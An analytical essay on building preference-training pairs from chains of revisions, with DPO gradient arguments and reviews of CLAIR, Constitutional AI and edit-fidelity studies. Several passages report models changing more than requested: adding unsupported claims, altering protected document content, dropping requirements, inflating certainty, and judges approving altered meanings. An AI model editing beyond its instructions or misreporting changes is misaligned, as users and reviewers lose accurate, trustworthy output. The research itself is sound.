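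Repeated rewriting can look like an improvement chain without containing single edits. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer prompts that people or another model had written to provoke harmful responses. The model then criticised its answer according to a written principle and revised it. It did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. Each round used a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, so about a third of the prompts had at least one principle come up more than once.

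These principles are much broader than an annotator's mark on a span. One critique request covers anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal, and the matching revision request tells the model to remove all of it. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the draft recommends an app. The revision replaces the whole draft with a warning about privacy and the law. This single step makes every necessary change, which leaves little to revise in later rounds.

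Bai and colleagues saw this pattern generally. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while later ones sometimes helped further but less obviously. A preference model trained on human judgements scored each round higher for harmlessness than the last, and lower for helpfulness. The number of different principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness scores, which is consistent with the impression that most rounds were general clean-ups rather than repairs of particular faults. An improvement chain repairs one fault from the annotator's list at each step and ends when the list is finished, so the fourth step can matter as much as the first.

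The two projects also use the versions differently. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reproduce the revised answers. They describe the training data in one place as the final revisions and in another as the revisions from every step. Either way, the model was trained on each revision as a standalone answer, with no link to the version before it. CH-Wang and colleagues paired each version with the one before it and trained the model to prefer the later one.

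## Steps that contain several edits

CH-Wang and colleagues discard a chain if one of its steps makes several repairs, even though the final version may be a perfectly good answer. Their concern is what a model would learn from that step. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training on a preference pair responds to everything in which the two answers differ, including things the critic never mentioned.
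2. A multi-edit step mixes several requested changes, and often adds others that nobody requested.
3. The pair has only one label, so training can't separate the changes that improved the answer from the rest.
4. Smaller steps therefore teach more precisely.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example of a revision that makes several edits at once. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to judge how well the phrase "A restaurant in Paris" fits a table of five restaurants. Its draft said in one sentence that two of the five were in Paris and in the next that three were. GPT-4-turbo, told only to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, changed the two to three. It also added a percentage, dropped a closing question, and wrote that the table reflects the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which nothing in the table supports. The revision then became the preferred answer in a training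 pair, so training on it encourages the unsupported claim as much as the corrected count.

### What a pair teaches

The first premise follows almost directly from the DPO loss, which compares the log-probabilities of the two answers. Up to the first difference, the model predicts the same words from the same context, so their contributions cancel and only the terms that differ remain in the loss.

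Training also uses the identical words after the first difference, so a small edit may affect more than the words it changes. Suppose two versions of the Nacho Daddy answer differ only in whether the tacos are small or large, and both conclude that the reviewer expects enough food for the price. The model predicts that conclusion from different text in each version, so training changes the probability of the conclusion as well as that of the edited word. That may be welcome here, since the conclusion fits small tacos better.

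D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the strongest test of whether irrelevant differences do harm. They built four sets of preference pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. In the first set, GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answer while keeping most of it, and the revision was marked as preferred. They call this method CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. In the last set, GPT-4-turbo answered the prompt from scratch, and its answer was automatically marked as preferred over Llama's. The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before this training.

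| Winner and loser | Average edit distance, in characters | Best result with any preference loss | Result with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 1,108 | +7.65 | +0.55 |
| Better over worse of two answers by Llama | 1,258 | +4.65 | +4.00 |
| Better over worse of two answers by other models | 1,203 | +2.70 | +1.10 |
| GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer over Llama's answer | 1,607 | −1.20 | −5.00 |

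Comparing the first and last rows is most informative because GPT-4-turbo wrote the winners in both. Its fresh answers were good enough that supervised fine-tuning on them, without the losers, raised the score by 2.45 points. They did harm only when used as winners in pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many differences between a fresh answer and Llama's that are unrelated to quality.

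The size of the advantage is less certain. The 7.65 points come from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, and the average over all 18 was 2.93. On a later edition of the benchmark, with different questions, CLAIR's best gain was 5.95 points, against 5.35 for pairs of Llama's own answers. Fresh answers helped a little there with two of the four preference losses. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges the answers, pairs of Llama's own answers gave better results than CLAIR. The loss mattered as much as the data. CLAIR's best result needed a loss that explicitly raises the winner's probability, and with DPO the gain almost disappeared on the first edition of the benchmark.

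These revisions were also much larger than single edits. The average difference was about 1,100 characters, or some 180 words' worth of changes, whereas deleting "and variety" takes 12 characters. That average is only 12% less than the distance between two separate answers by Llama, although the paper describes CLAIR's pairs as the most closely matched "by a wide margin". So the experiment supports revising an answer over replacing it, but it can't show whether a model learns more from five small revisions than from one large one. CH-Wang and colleagues did compare the two, but the advantage of small steps was not statistically significant.

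### Changes nobody asked for

Computer code is good for measuring unrequested changes because a researcher who plants a bug knows the smallest repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) broke 400 working Python functions in one or two places each and asked models to fix them. One function needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them to validate and clean the input. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Other models' typical repairs of this function inserted as few as two lines.

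Zhu and colleagues measure the excess as

$$E = d(M,C) - d(G,C)$$

where C is the broken program, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair. The distance d is the number of token edits divided by the length of the longer program. The average excess was 0.195, so the models changed roughly a fifth more of the function than they needed to. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the excess fell to 0.131 and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

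This is the best objection to the second premise, since it suggests that models make many unrequested changes because nobody told them not to. Claude Opus 4.7 made few even without that instruction. But the functions had only one or two faults each, so an overlong critique can't explain the unrequested changes. A reviser given one complaint can still make several edits in a single step, and a chain of five steps gives it five chances to do so.

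The smallest edit that would fix a passage of prose isn't known, but human revisions can serve as a standard. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues compared how students and three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had written the essays in 2021 and revised them after comments from an expert, and the models received the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns.

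One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion but dropped "perhaps". The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason now counts against its conclusion. The researchers may have caused some of the changes beyond grammar by giving the model directions it couldn't follow together, since the expert's comments asked for better arguments while the instruction allowed only grammar corrections.

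An agent can make every requested change correctly and still damage other parts of a document. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three AI agents on edits to spreadsheets, slides and text documents, and checked the requested changes separately from the content that was supposed to stay the same. On tasks of medium difficulty, Codex made every requested change in 49 files or sets of files, but altered protected content in five of them. Another agent, WorkBuddy, made every requested change in 45, but altered protected content in eight of them. In a further task, WorkBuddy correctly moved a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the requirement for a compliant invoice from the same rule. Somebody checking only the new deadline would have approved the edit. Rewriting a paragraph of an answer can likewise alter a passage in it that an annotator liked.

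Skipped requests are harder to notice because they leave no trace in the revised text. Wadhwa and colleagues read 50 revisions to check whether the reviser had carried out each point of the feedback. GPT-4 carried out 92% of the points, a fine-tuned Llama 3 96%, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 only 69%. If GPT-4 skips points independently of one another, it will miss at least one about a third of the time when the feedback has five points. The resulting pair would still be labeled "improved", but the model would learn nothing from it about the fault that both versions share.

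### How a good change hides a bad one

One obvious solution is to have a person or a model read each revision before it becomes training data. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well this works when many things change at once. He altered one word or short phrase in each of 80 passages to make the claim stronger, such as by changing "some streams" to "all streams". He left the rest of the passage unchanged in one version and had a model reword everything except the altered sentence in the other. Four model judges then assessed whether each version preserved the original meaning.

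DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 altered passages when the alteration was the only change and 60 of 77 when it came with a rewrite. For Qwen 3.8, wrong approvals rose from 1 of 78 to 27 of 78. Among passages judged both ways, the rate of wrong approval rose by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge, and no judge wrongly approved a passage only when the alteration stood alone.

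The judges sometimes noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected this change on its own but approved it within the rewrite, calling it a "minor" shift. It seems to have applied a looser standard when everything else had changed too. When Kaliutau added a short checklist to the prompt, telling the judges to look at certainty, frequency, scope and similar matters, DeepSeek's false approvals fell to one in 78.

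With a checklist, however, one judge, GLM 5.3 Flash, began to reject some harmless versions in which only a heading was new, accepting 69 of 77. It is also unclear what the experiment isolates, because 20 of 24 rewrites that Kaliutau examined may have changed the meaning in other places too. Those extra changes would have given the judges more reasons to reject the rewrites, which makes the approvals look worse. All the judges were models, and people may do better or worse.

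### Whether smaller steps teach more precisely

The usual reply to the third premise, that accidental differences cancel out over thousands of pairs, is weaker for revisions than for ordinary comparisons because the reviser writes every winning answer. Any habit it has will therefore appear far more often in the winning answers than in the losing ones.

Revisers do have such habits. Abdulhai and colleagues found that all three models made the essays more impersonal and more favourable to self-driving cars. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models paraphrase or simplify sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim more certain as to make it less certain. For example, when a radiology report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease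 as the explanation. A developer who trains on a few thousand revisions with this tendency will teach the model overconfidence along with the changes the critics asked for.

Smaller steps should help, and the implicit reward r from DPO gives one way to see how. Over a chain, the difference in reward between the final version and the draft is the sum of the differences at each step:

$$r(x,a^*) - r(x,a_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, r(x,a_i) - r(x,a_{i-1}) \,\big]$$

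Training on the whole rewrite only requires the sum of the differences to be positive. Suppose a model partway through training assigns differences of 2, 1 and −0.5 to three repairs, so the third still has the wrong sign. The sum is 2.5 and the loss on the whole rewrite is only 0.079, so the model will learn little more from that pair. A separate pair for the third repair would have a loss of 0.974, and the model would continue to learn from it.

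All of this assumes that the third repair was an improvement. If it was a mistake, a model trained on the separate pair will learn the mistake more strongly than it would have from the whole rewrite. CH-Wang and colleagues label every later version as better without asking anyone, so dividing a rewrite into steps adds no information about which changes were good. It does make the changes easier to judge, because an annotator can accept or reject each repair separately.

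At the very start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so the updates from the separate steps add up to exactly the update from the whole rewrite. Any extra precision from training on separate steps can only come later, as pairs that the model already orders correctly lose weight and the others keep theirs.

### Damage over repeated edits

Each step of a chain is also another chance to spoil something. The arithmetic is the same as for a chain's chance of passing the structural check. If each step introduces a new error with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of getting through k steps without one is

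$$P(\text{no new error}) = (1-p)^k$$

If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error (p = 0.05), a chain of five steps introduces none 77% of the time, and a chain of 20 steps only 36% of the time. By this estimate, one large revision is safer than five small ones if its chance of introducing an error is below 23%.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) published figures in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* that can be used to check the independence assumption. They asked models to edit a document and then undo the edit, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging them. A perfect editor would recover the original. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. More than 80% of the loss came from occasional severe failures, in which a single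 round trip lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100.

In the table below, the middle column is what the formula predicts from the first column.

| Model | Runs with a severe failure in the first round trip | Predicted by the tenth | Measured by the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |

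The simple formula assumes that failures are independent, which overstates how fast they spread, so it is closer to a pessimistic guess than a forecast. Failures probably cluster, because some documents and kinds of edit are harder for a model than others. A run that has gone several round trips without a failure is likely to involve the easier ones.

The test was also much harsher than an improvement chain, because most of the documents had several thousand tokens and the edits reorganised them thoroughly. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 preserved 96.1% of the content after six edits. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, and scores were rising quickly. At the end of the full test, GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%.

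Smaller distortions also accumulate. Belem and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the claims in the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For sentences from research papers, most of the change came in the first round. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles, and factual accuracy was still declining after 100 rounds. The models reworded everything in every round, but a reviser working on one span should copy most of the answer, so a chain of such edits should drift more slowly.

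An error in the middle of a chain does less harm in preference training than in supervised fine-tuning on the final version. If the second step wrongly makes the tacos large, every later version will contain the mistake, but a1 and a2 are the only pair in which just one answer has it. In later pairs, both answers have it. In supervised fine-tuning, the mistake is part of the target, so the model is trained to reproduce it.

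### When a larger step is better

Some corrections require edits to many sentences. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) gave models synthetic research papers and asked them to change one fact, such as the number of documents in a dataset from 215 to 80. Such a paper may also call the dataset "medium-scale" or mention "a few hundred items", and the change makes both descriptions wrong. Each change affected about 16 other sentences on average. Models updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the number, but the best of the five systems corrected only 70.5% of those that described it in other words, and the weakest corrected 14.8%.

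All of these changes belong to one edit, like the conclusion that had to change with the size of the tacos. If the reviser misses one, no later step will fix it, because the annotator had no reason to mark sentences that were correct in the draft. Small edits are safe only where the rest of the answer doesn't depend on the edited passage.

Intermediate versions can be worse than both the original and the final answer, as with the restaurant's repeated wrong name. Similarly, if an annotator finds the tone too stiff in five paragraphs, the stepwise pairs teach the model to prefer a partly relaxed answer to a consistently stiff one. In such cases, it helps to give the reviser all the feedback at once, as Wadhwa and colleagues did.

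Restructuring is the hardest kind of revision to divide into single edits. An annotator might want each expectation in the Nacho Daddy draft next to the dining trend that bears on it, and a half-restructured answer would not make sense. Models also have the most trouble with this kind of revision. Laban and colleagues found that edits which reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into classes, were much harder for GPT-5.2 than local ones. Edits that combined several operations were also harder than those with only one.

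A reviser that writes out the whole answer at each of k small steps also produces k times as much text as one that makes all the repairs at once. CH-Wang and colleagues found the added expense negligible compared with the annotators' time, though they note that a single step would be a cheaper way to produce a pair of draft and final version. The added delay matters more if a person is waiting for the revised answer.

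Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing them and running code, which might let a model change only the relevant lines instead of copying the rest. The models preserved less of the documents with the tools than without them, by six points on average and by three for GPT-5.4. They also read two to five times as much text. The setup was basic, and a better one might reverse the result.

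A compromise is to have the reviser list the repairs first and then make them all in one pass. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in professional Chinese writing, counts edits per 100 characters, including in texts without errors, where the right number is zero. An agent that had to list its corrections before making them over-corrected much less than models that found and fixed errors in a single step. But in Kruthof's experiment, Claude Opus corrected 70.5% of reworded descriptions without a plan and only 55.5% with one. Both results make sense if a list makes the reviser more cautious, which would prevent needless edits but could also make it miss further changes that a correction requires but the list leaves out.

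### Checking the difference

CH-Wang and colleagues use edit distance to reject multi-edit steps, but it is a poor measure of how much a step changes the meaning, as the change from small tacos to large ones showed. One of Kaliutau's alterations replaces a single word, turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent", yet a true value of 1.49 percent is compatible with the first claim and makes the second false. Shuffling a recipe's list of ingredients, by contrast, changes a lot of text but makes no difference to the cook. Similarly, a revision that touches 17 sentences may be a single correction made everywhere it is needed.

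More sophisticated similarity measures don't solve this. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each of their 52 fields. The one for recipes, for example, extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps. General-purpose measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these programs' scores.

Edit distance did much better on code. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs for Zhu and colleagues. In about 95% of the pairs they could decide, the majority found the repair with the smaller excess distance easier to review. But both repairs had already passed the tests, so the distance only had to measure unnecessary change, not whether the program worked. Even then, when the researchers examined 100 unusually large repairs, about 18% of those they could classify were legitimate alternatives, so a large distance justifies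 reviewing a revision but not discarding it unseen.

For answers that rest on a document, the two main alternatives are an automatic check of each sentence against the source and a person who reads the marked differences between two versions. They miss different things:

| Fault in the revision | Edit distance | Check against the source | Person reading the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a point of the critique | Only if nothing changed | Only if the point was a factual error | Only with the critique at hand |
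| Lost a passage the annotator liked | Only if it was long | No | Yes |
| Added a claim without support | Only if it was long | Yes | Only with the source at hand |
| Reversed a claim with one word | No | Yes, if the source covers it | Yes |
| Left other sentences out of date | No | Yes, if the source covers them | No, because they didn't change |

These are the faults each method could catch in principle. Kaliutau's judges could see the original passage and still approved altered claims, so an automatic check needs precise instructions about what counts as a change of meaning. It also works better when it checks each sentence separately, as Wadhwa and colleagues do with MiniCheck, than when it gives one verdict for the whole answer.

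A person can judge things the automatic check cannot, but only when the difference is small enough to read carefully. When each step contains one edit, an annotator can see the complaint next to the change meant to answer it, and decide in a few seconds whether only "and variety" has been removed. The weak point is the case in the last row of the table, where a correction makes a sentence three paragraphs down false. Someone who reads only the marked changes will miss that sentence, so the source check has to cover the whole answer after every step, including the parts the reviser copied.

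## Making preference pairs from a chain

Preference training uses pairs of answers, so developers must decide which versions in an improvement chain to pair. Their choice determines how many pairs the chain yields and how much each repair counts in training.

### Ways to pair the versions

A chain of four edits has five versions, a0 to a4. In every pair, the later version is the preferred answer. The last column of the table shows, for each repair in order, in how many pairs only the preferred answer has that repair.

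| Rejected and preferred answers | Pairs from four edits | Pairs from n edits | Pairs containing each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and first edit | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Draft and final version (full-rewrite pair) | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Neighbouring versions (adjacent pairs) | 4 | n | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Each earlier version and the final one | 4 | n | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Any earlier version and any later one | 10 | n(n+1)/2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |

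The ten pairs in the last row contain no more information than the four adjacent ones, because if a1 is better than a0 and a2 is better than a1, then a2 is better than a0. The other six pairs only change how much weight each repair gets, and they favour the middle repairs for no good reason. CH-Wang and colleagues collected 277 chains, which would produce at least 3,700 pairs with this method, compared with 1,303 adjacent ones. They tested only the first three rows.

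Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use the fourth row's approach for mathematics. A model solves each problem with eight different strategies, such as working backwards, and they pair the best solution with each of the other seven instead of forming all 28 pairs. They argue that comparing the second-best strategy with the third-best uses training to rank strategies the model shouldn't use. This argument is weaker for a chain, because the difference between a1 and a2 is a repair that the final version keeps, so learning to prefer a2 also moves the model towards a4.

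A pair can also be smaller than a whole answer. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) includes a version of the DPO loss that compares only a corrected span with the original span, given the same text before it. In the Nacho Daddy answer, the shared text would be "The reviewer values the quality", followed by either "of the nachos" or "and variety of the nachos". This loss excludes the rest of the answer, so training can't change how the model writes a conclusion that depends on the correction. The paper's main method trains on the corrected spans alone, and a systematic comparison with DPO is left to future work.

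### Labels nobody checked

All these pairs rely on the assumption that each step improved the answer, which nobody checked. If one step in ten makes the answer worse, one adjacent label in ten is wrong. The full-rewrite label will usually still be right, because the other repairs improve the answer more than the bad step harms it.

Revisions can easily stop helping. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had a model repeatedly revise answers using its own feedback. Without a check, the fifth revision beat the second in only 33% of comparisons. When the model also judged every revision and stopped at the first one it didn't prefer, the fifth beat the second 81% of the time. The 81% figure overstates the judge's contribution because it includes only answers whose first five revisions all passed. The model also had no human complaints to work through, whereas a reviser with a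 list of five real faults should still have a useful edit to make at the fifth step.

The judge was less reliable when the differences were small. Cayir and colleagues showed it each pair of neighbouring versions ten more times, in random order, to test whether its verdict stayed the same. It always did for the draft and first revision, but consistency fell to 80% within four revisions. For the last accepted version and the one the judge had rejected, consistency was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Smaller revisions therefore need more checking, but a general-purpose judge is less able to check them.

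There is also a theoretical question about whether an edit counts as a preference in the sense that DPO requires. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give a condition under which it does:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here q(y′|x,y) is the probability that a user who receives answer y to prompt x will change it to y′, and π\* is the ideal model. If the ideal model is ten times as likely to write y′ as y, users must be ten times as likely to change y into y′ as the reverse. A pair arises when the model writes one of the two answers and the user changes it to the other. Misra and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two possible orders and find that the chance of y′ being the edited version depends only on the difference in quality between the answers. This matches the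 Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using DPO.

Improvement chains don't fit this condition well. A reviser that has to remove "and variety" will practically never put it back, and with no reverse edits the equation holds only if the ideal model never writes the phrase. The derivation also assumes that the model being trained wrote the rejected answer without help. That is true of a0, but a1, a2 and a3 were revised using the critique. The theory therefore supports pairs that start from the draft more strongly than the later adjacent pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues consider the right way to train on revisions an open question, because a revision may raise an answer's reward without showing by how much.

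### Seven models

CH-Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of pair by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had written the drafts and revisions. One copy received only supervised fine-tuning on the 277 final versions. They trained five others on different sets of preference pairs: ordinary comparisons of two separate answers, first edits, full rewrites, all 1,303 adjacent pairs, and a sample of 277 adjacent pairs. The comparison also included the original model without further training, for a total of seven models.

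All seven models answered new prompts. Four people made 263 of the 840 possible comparisons between answers to 40 prompts, an average of only 12 or 13 for each pair of models. A judge based on GPT-4 made all 2,898 possible comparisons on 138 prompts. The intervals in the table are for the difference between each model's score and the score of the model in the last row.

| Training data | Human Elo | 95% interval for difference | Machine Elo | 95% interval for difference |
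|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| SFT on final versions | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Adjacent pairs, reduced to 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
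| All 1,303 adjacent pairs | 1634 | – | 1629 | – |

An Elo score summarises the results of many contests in one number per competitor. The probability that model i beats model j is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where R_i and R_j are their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program finds the scores that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, counting a draw as half a win.

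The model trained on all adjacent pairs leads the one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which is an expected win rate of 73% under the formula. It leads the full-rewrite model by 22 points, an expected win rate of 53%.

### How firm the differences are

With so few prompts, a different set could easily have given different scores. To estimate how much the scores might vary, CH-Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores for each sample. The intervals contain the middle 95% of these recalculated scores.

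For human judges, the advantage over ordinary comparisons is barely statistically significant. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates from just above 50% to 81%. The top model was also chosen after the results were known, and the paper doesn't mention any correction for comparing it with six others. The machine judge provides better evidence because its interval is far from zero.

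The advantage over full rewrites is not significant with either judge. In human comparisons, the data are compatible with a win rate for the adjacent-pair model anywhere from 43% to 71%. The paper's abstract reports that the method outperforms full rewrites, but the body describes the gain as small and not statistically significant. A footnote also wrongly credits 9% more annotation time with the rise from 1612 to 1634. Full rewrites require the same marked spans, so the extra time instead accounts for the rise from 1465.

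It is less clear how first edits compare with the others. They differ reliably from the top model when the machine judges, but not when people do. Under both kinds of judge, they score about 60 points above ordinary comparisons, but the paper gives intervals only for differences from the top model, so it is hard to tell whether this lead is significant.

Reducing the adjacent pairs to 277 tests small steps more fairly, because the full-rewrite model also had 277 pairs. The adjacent-pair model finishes 8 points ahead with human judges and 15 points behind with the machine judge, which amounts to a tie. But the reduced set contains only 277 of the 1,303 repairs in the full rewrites. If the tie is real, training on about a fifth of the repairs worked as well as training on all of them.

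CH-Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that marking a single span per answer could work well, but their results for first edits suggest otherwise. Those pairs also contain one repair per answer, and the resulting model scored 95 points lower with people and 167 lower with the machine. Nearly four fifths of a random sample of adjacent pairs would come from later in a chain, where both answers already contain earlier repairs that required the annotator's other marks.

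This gap has at least two possible explanations. The first edits may all be to the openings of answers. If so, marking one span at a random place would solve the problem, but this explanation holds only if the reviser worked from left to right, which is unclear from the paper's prompt. Alternatively, the model may learn more from later pairs because both answers in them are better, in which case marking one span would not be enough. Repairing one randomly chosen span in each draft, and leaving the other faults alone, would help to decide between these explanations.

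### What else differed between the models

CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models trained on revisions on the final versions first, then trained them on pairs. The ordinary-comparison model started from the original Llama, since a developer who has only comparisons has no final versions to use. Fine-tuning alone barely changed the score, so the advantage it gave was probably small. But it may have made the preferred answers more probable, which would have helped the training on pairs in a way the score didn't reflect.

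The training loss also differed between kinds of pair. The researchers tried four losses for each kind and kept the model that did best on separate validation data. DPO worked best for ordinary comparisons, and a variant called APO-down worked best for all the revision pairs. This is a sensible way to give each method its best chance, but it means the results reflect both the data and the loss.

A more serious gap is that the experiment trained no model on revisions made without a human critique. Llama could have reread the source and improved its draft without human help, producing a full-rewrite pair. Without that control, the experiment can't separate the effect of people's marks from the effect of a second attempt. In Scheurer and colleagues' work on summaries, a second attempt without a critique sometimes accounted for much of the improvement.

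The source of the 277 ordinary comparisons is also unclear, because each comparison needs two answers and the dataset contains 277 annotated answers in total. The paper doesn't report the length of the trained models' answers, which matters because both people and machine judges tend to favour longer ones. It also doesn't specify whether the four judges were the four people who wrote the critiques. If they were, the result would show that the model learned those people's tastes, but it would be weaker evidence that other people would prefer its answers.

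Finally, CH-Wang and colleagues tested the method on one model with 8 billion parameters, which answered deliberately difficult questions about a supplied document. They don't know whether the method would improve the best current models, and they expect tasks such as tutoring or programming to need different checklists of faults.

### When small steps add up to a full rewrite

The DPO formula gives a reason to expect similar results from adjacent pairs and full rewrites. The argument below follows from the formula and is not a finding by CH-Wang and colleagues.

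DPO's loss depends on the margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. For step i of a chain and for the full rewrite, the margins are

$$m_i = r(x,a_i) - r(x,a_{i-1}), \qquad M = r(x,a^*) - r(x,a_0)$$

The rewards of the intermediate versions cancel when the steps are added up, so M = m_1 + m_2 + ... + m_n.

A pair with margin m has the loss −log σ(m). Training follows the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the model's parameters change. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradients are

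$$\text{adjacent pairs: } -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i \qquad\qquad \text{full rewrite: } -\,\sigma(-M) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla m_i$$

Before training, every margin is 0 and σ(0) = ½, so both expressions equal −½ Σ∇m_i, and the adjacent pairs together give the same gradient as the single full-rewrite pair. With all ten pairs from a chain of four edits, the same calculation gives the edits weights of 4, 6, 6 and 4, as in the last row of the first table.

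Adjacent pairs and full-rewrite pairs get different weights as soon as the margins grow. Suppose four repairs each have a margin of 0.5, so that M = 2. Each adjacent pair then has a weight of σ(−0.5) = 0.38, while the full-rewrite pair has a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12. Training on adjacent pairs therefore pushes each repair about three times as hard as training on the full-rewrite pair. If the margins are uneven, adjacent pairs also give more weight to the repairs with smaller margins. If the margins are similar, the two methods differ mostly in how hard they push, and more training on full rewrites might have the same effect.

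In practice, the two methods start to differ even earlier. CH-Wang and colleagues updated the model after every four pairs, so one pass through the data took 326 updates for all the adjacent pairs and about 70 for the full rewrites. Their optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, so a pair with one small repair can move the model about as far as a pair with five. This is another reason to look at the set reduced to 277 pairs, which took the same number of updates per pass as the full rewrites.

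The exact equality is also specific to DPO, which failed on adjacent pairs in these experiments. APO-down depends on the reward of an individual answer as well as on the margin, so the intermediate versions don't cancel.

### Why pairs helped when imitation didn't

Supervised fine-tuning on the final versions left the model 6 points below the original, while training on full-rewrite pairs, which use those same texts as the preferred answers, brought its score to 1612. It seems odd that the texts helped so much as preferred answers when they didn't help as fine-tuning targets.

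Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) produced a more extreme case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, the average was 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it was 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average stayed at about six. Fine-tuning moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples, while DPO on the unequal pairs taught it to use more headings.

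The effect extends beyond headings. Geng and colleagues took pairs from a public dataset whose answers all came from models weaker than Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. The final version of a chain therefore only has to be better than the draft, not better than what the model can already write.

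The 81 headings also point to a risk. If annotators often complain that a passage lacks depth, and the reviser responds by adding a sentence or two, the model will learn from the pairs that longer is better, but not when to stop adding.

Geng and colleagues also found that once the preferred answer was reasonably good, the difference in quality between it and the rejected answer mattered most. This fits the finding that full rewrites scored higher than first edits, because several repairs usually improve an answer more than one does. It doesn't explain why the 277 adjacent pairs, with one repair each, did as well as the full rewrites.

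Misra and colleagues tested partial improvements directly, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A second model, Qwen3 32B, simulated a user with hidden style preferences, such as brevity or bullet points. In one condition the simulated user edited each answer to meet every preference, and in the other it edited each answer to meet only some of them. The table shows how much editing the trained models' answers still needed, as a fraction of their length, so lower is better.

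| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edited answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edited answer | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

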